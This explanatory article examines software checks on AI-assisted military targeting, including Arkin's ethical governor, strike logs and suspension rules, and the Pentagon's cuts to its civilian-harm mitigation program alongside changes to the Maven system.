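The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed in 2007 that an armed robot should have an "ethical governor," a separate program that checks every lethal action before the robot carries it out. He named it after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor would allow an attack only under these conditions:

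no prohibition applies, and at least one order requires the attack, and expected civilian harm ≤ the limit for that target

The prohibitions come from the law of war, and the orders come from the mission and its rules of engagement. If the first two conditions hold, the governor searches for a combination of weapon, aim point and firing position that meets the third condition. In one of Arkin's simulations, based on a real event in Afghanistan, a drone finds a group of fighters gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocks an attack there, though it may allow one after they leave.

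Arkin added a number he called "guilt," which rises when a strike causes more civilian harm than the robot predicted. As it rises, the robot loses access to its most destructive weapons and eventually to all of them. This works only if the robot can detect the harm it caused, and the robot would miss people buried under a roof.

The governor can recognize the cemetery because it has coordinates. Many other rules need information that a sensor can't supply.

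| Rule | What software needs | Can engineers encode it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stay outside 300 meters of a listed hospital | Coordinates | Yes, if the list is right |
| Stop after 20 minutes | A clock | Yes |
| Spare a vehicle with a red cross | Reliable recognition of the emblem | Partly; dirt, darkness or distance may hide it |
| Spare a person who is surrendering | Recognition of what someone intends | Only in clear cases |
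| Cause no excessive harm | A judgment of value | No, except as a ceiling someone has chosen |

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed a more modest version. Their "minimally just" AI would block attacks on a narrow set of plainly unlawful targets, such as those marked with a red cross, but would not otherwise decide what a weapon may attack. If an enemy unlawfully painted red crosses on ammunition trucks, the weapon would spare a lawful target, but commanders could respond by other means. The proposal is attractive because most of its errors would be to block lawful attacks, so it could hardly make a weapon more dangerous to civilians unless users treated any attack it did not block as approved.

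Language models let engineers state the rules in ordinary English instead of translating every treaty article into code. But the best model in Li and colleagues' tests still broke the law in 8 percent of cases, so a written instruction can't replace a firm limit. A force could let the model draft a plan and have a simple separate program reject any aim point near a listed hospital. DARPA's ASIMOV program is developing benchmarks to measure how well autonomous systems can follow military ethics in situations of varying difficulty.

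### Logs, alarms and suspension

After a strike, investigators need to reconstruct what the software and its users did. A useful log would record the model version, the image or report the model received, the score it gave, the threshold, the checks that users ran and how long each person reviewed the result. Someone also has to add what the target later turned out to be, so the log would need a field for it.

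US investigations have rarely examined the software. Airwars reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments and found that none had examined the technology used to select a target. After the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a US spokesperson said an internal investigation had found "no indication" that AI was used, but this offers little reassurance if nobody had to record its use.

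Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarizes figures on US strikes in Somalia that Airwars compiled for The Intercept. In the two years before Maven arrived, 64 alleged US strikes killed at least 25 civilians, and in the two years after, 153 killed at least 79. Civilian deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. But President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived. If the logs showed which strikes used AI, investigators could compare them with other strikes under the same rules.

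A unit can also use its logs to detect a rise in errors. Suppose a system normally gets 5 percent of its identifications wrong, and the unit checks 20 of them afterwards. Chance alone would produce four or more errors less than 2 percent of the time, so the unit could agree in advance to suspend the system if it finds that many. But if the error rate had risen to 20 percent, a single batch of 20 would trigger the suspension only 59 percent of the time. In war, it may also take weeks to find out what even 20 targets really were.

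A single grave incident may justify a pause, even without statistics. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after serious civilian harm. To answer the obvious objection that the enemy would not pause, a force could limit the suspension to the function or type of target involved, for example by requiring manual checks of all buildings while the system continues to track ships. This requires enough trained people, and an army that has replaced 2,000 targeting staff with 20 and a software platform may have too few to work without the platform.

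The public AI Incident Database lists Minab as *Incident 1492*. The entry relies on press reports and describes the targeting system as "purportedly" AI-enabled. Confirming or refuting that allegation would require the Pentagon's logs.

### The US civilian-harm program

The Pentagon once had a program that could have made many of these checks. In 2022 it adopted a plan called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, which placed specialists in the regional commands and led to a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence the next year. The plan called for mapping where civilians were, analyzing risks before attacks, and investigating harm afterwards (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Some staff acted as a red team that argued against proposed strikes. Wes Bryant, then the center's head of harm assessments, told the Daily Herald that they had no vote on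 planned strikes and no power of legal review.

In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders how far to cut the civilian-protection program. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), nine commands chose the mildest option, a 65 percent cut in staff, and two asked for no cuts. Central Command warned in a memo that a smaller program would increase the risk of "target misidentification." The Army's civilian leadership disagreed, calling the program redundant.

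Hegseth cut the program much more deeply than the commanders had advised. It had a little under 200 people before the cuts and about two dozen, some part-time, when the Iran war began. Central Command had one person left. Defense One says its team started with 16 people and needed at least nine, while The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) puts the earlier team at ten. The center went from 40 people to nine. A letter published by Senator Luján's office (2026) adds that the cuts removed civilian-harm specialists from the teams that develop targets.

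The Pentagon has never formally announced the program's end. In April 2025 a spokesperson told The Intercept (2025) that there was nothing new to announce about closures or policy. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, wrote in December 2025 that the department was still working with the center and reviewing its future, according to Puresource News. In April 2026 he proposed restoring 70 full-time posts. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the department's inspector general found in May that officials had been shutting down parts of the plan and had ended funding without announcing a decision. In August Defense One reported that a partial revival could come soon. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that in September the United States stayed away from a NATO meeting of a civilian-protection group it had co-founded.

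Current and former members of the program told ProPublica that nobody can show a full staff would have prevented the Minab strike, though they thought it could have made a difference and would have led to faster inquiries. The effect of short staffing on investigations is easier to see. Admiral Cooper said in May that he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, and that the US had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. The Pentagon had also abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm.

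The center developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97 percent in an Army exercise. The Intercept gives no comparable figure for accuracy. A defense official said a related tool in Maven gave civilians a "better layer of protection."

Central Command has expanded this use of software since Minab. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing a Bloomberg report from September 2026, says the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, which can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building is in civilian use. The command also added more public information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

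These changes address the failures reported at Minab, especially if the public information comes from outside the military databases. Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets on its own and that commanders make those decisions. Maven also can't correct the authoritative databases. When it flags an old entry, an analyst still has to investigate and change the record, or the same entry may appear on the next target list.
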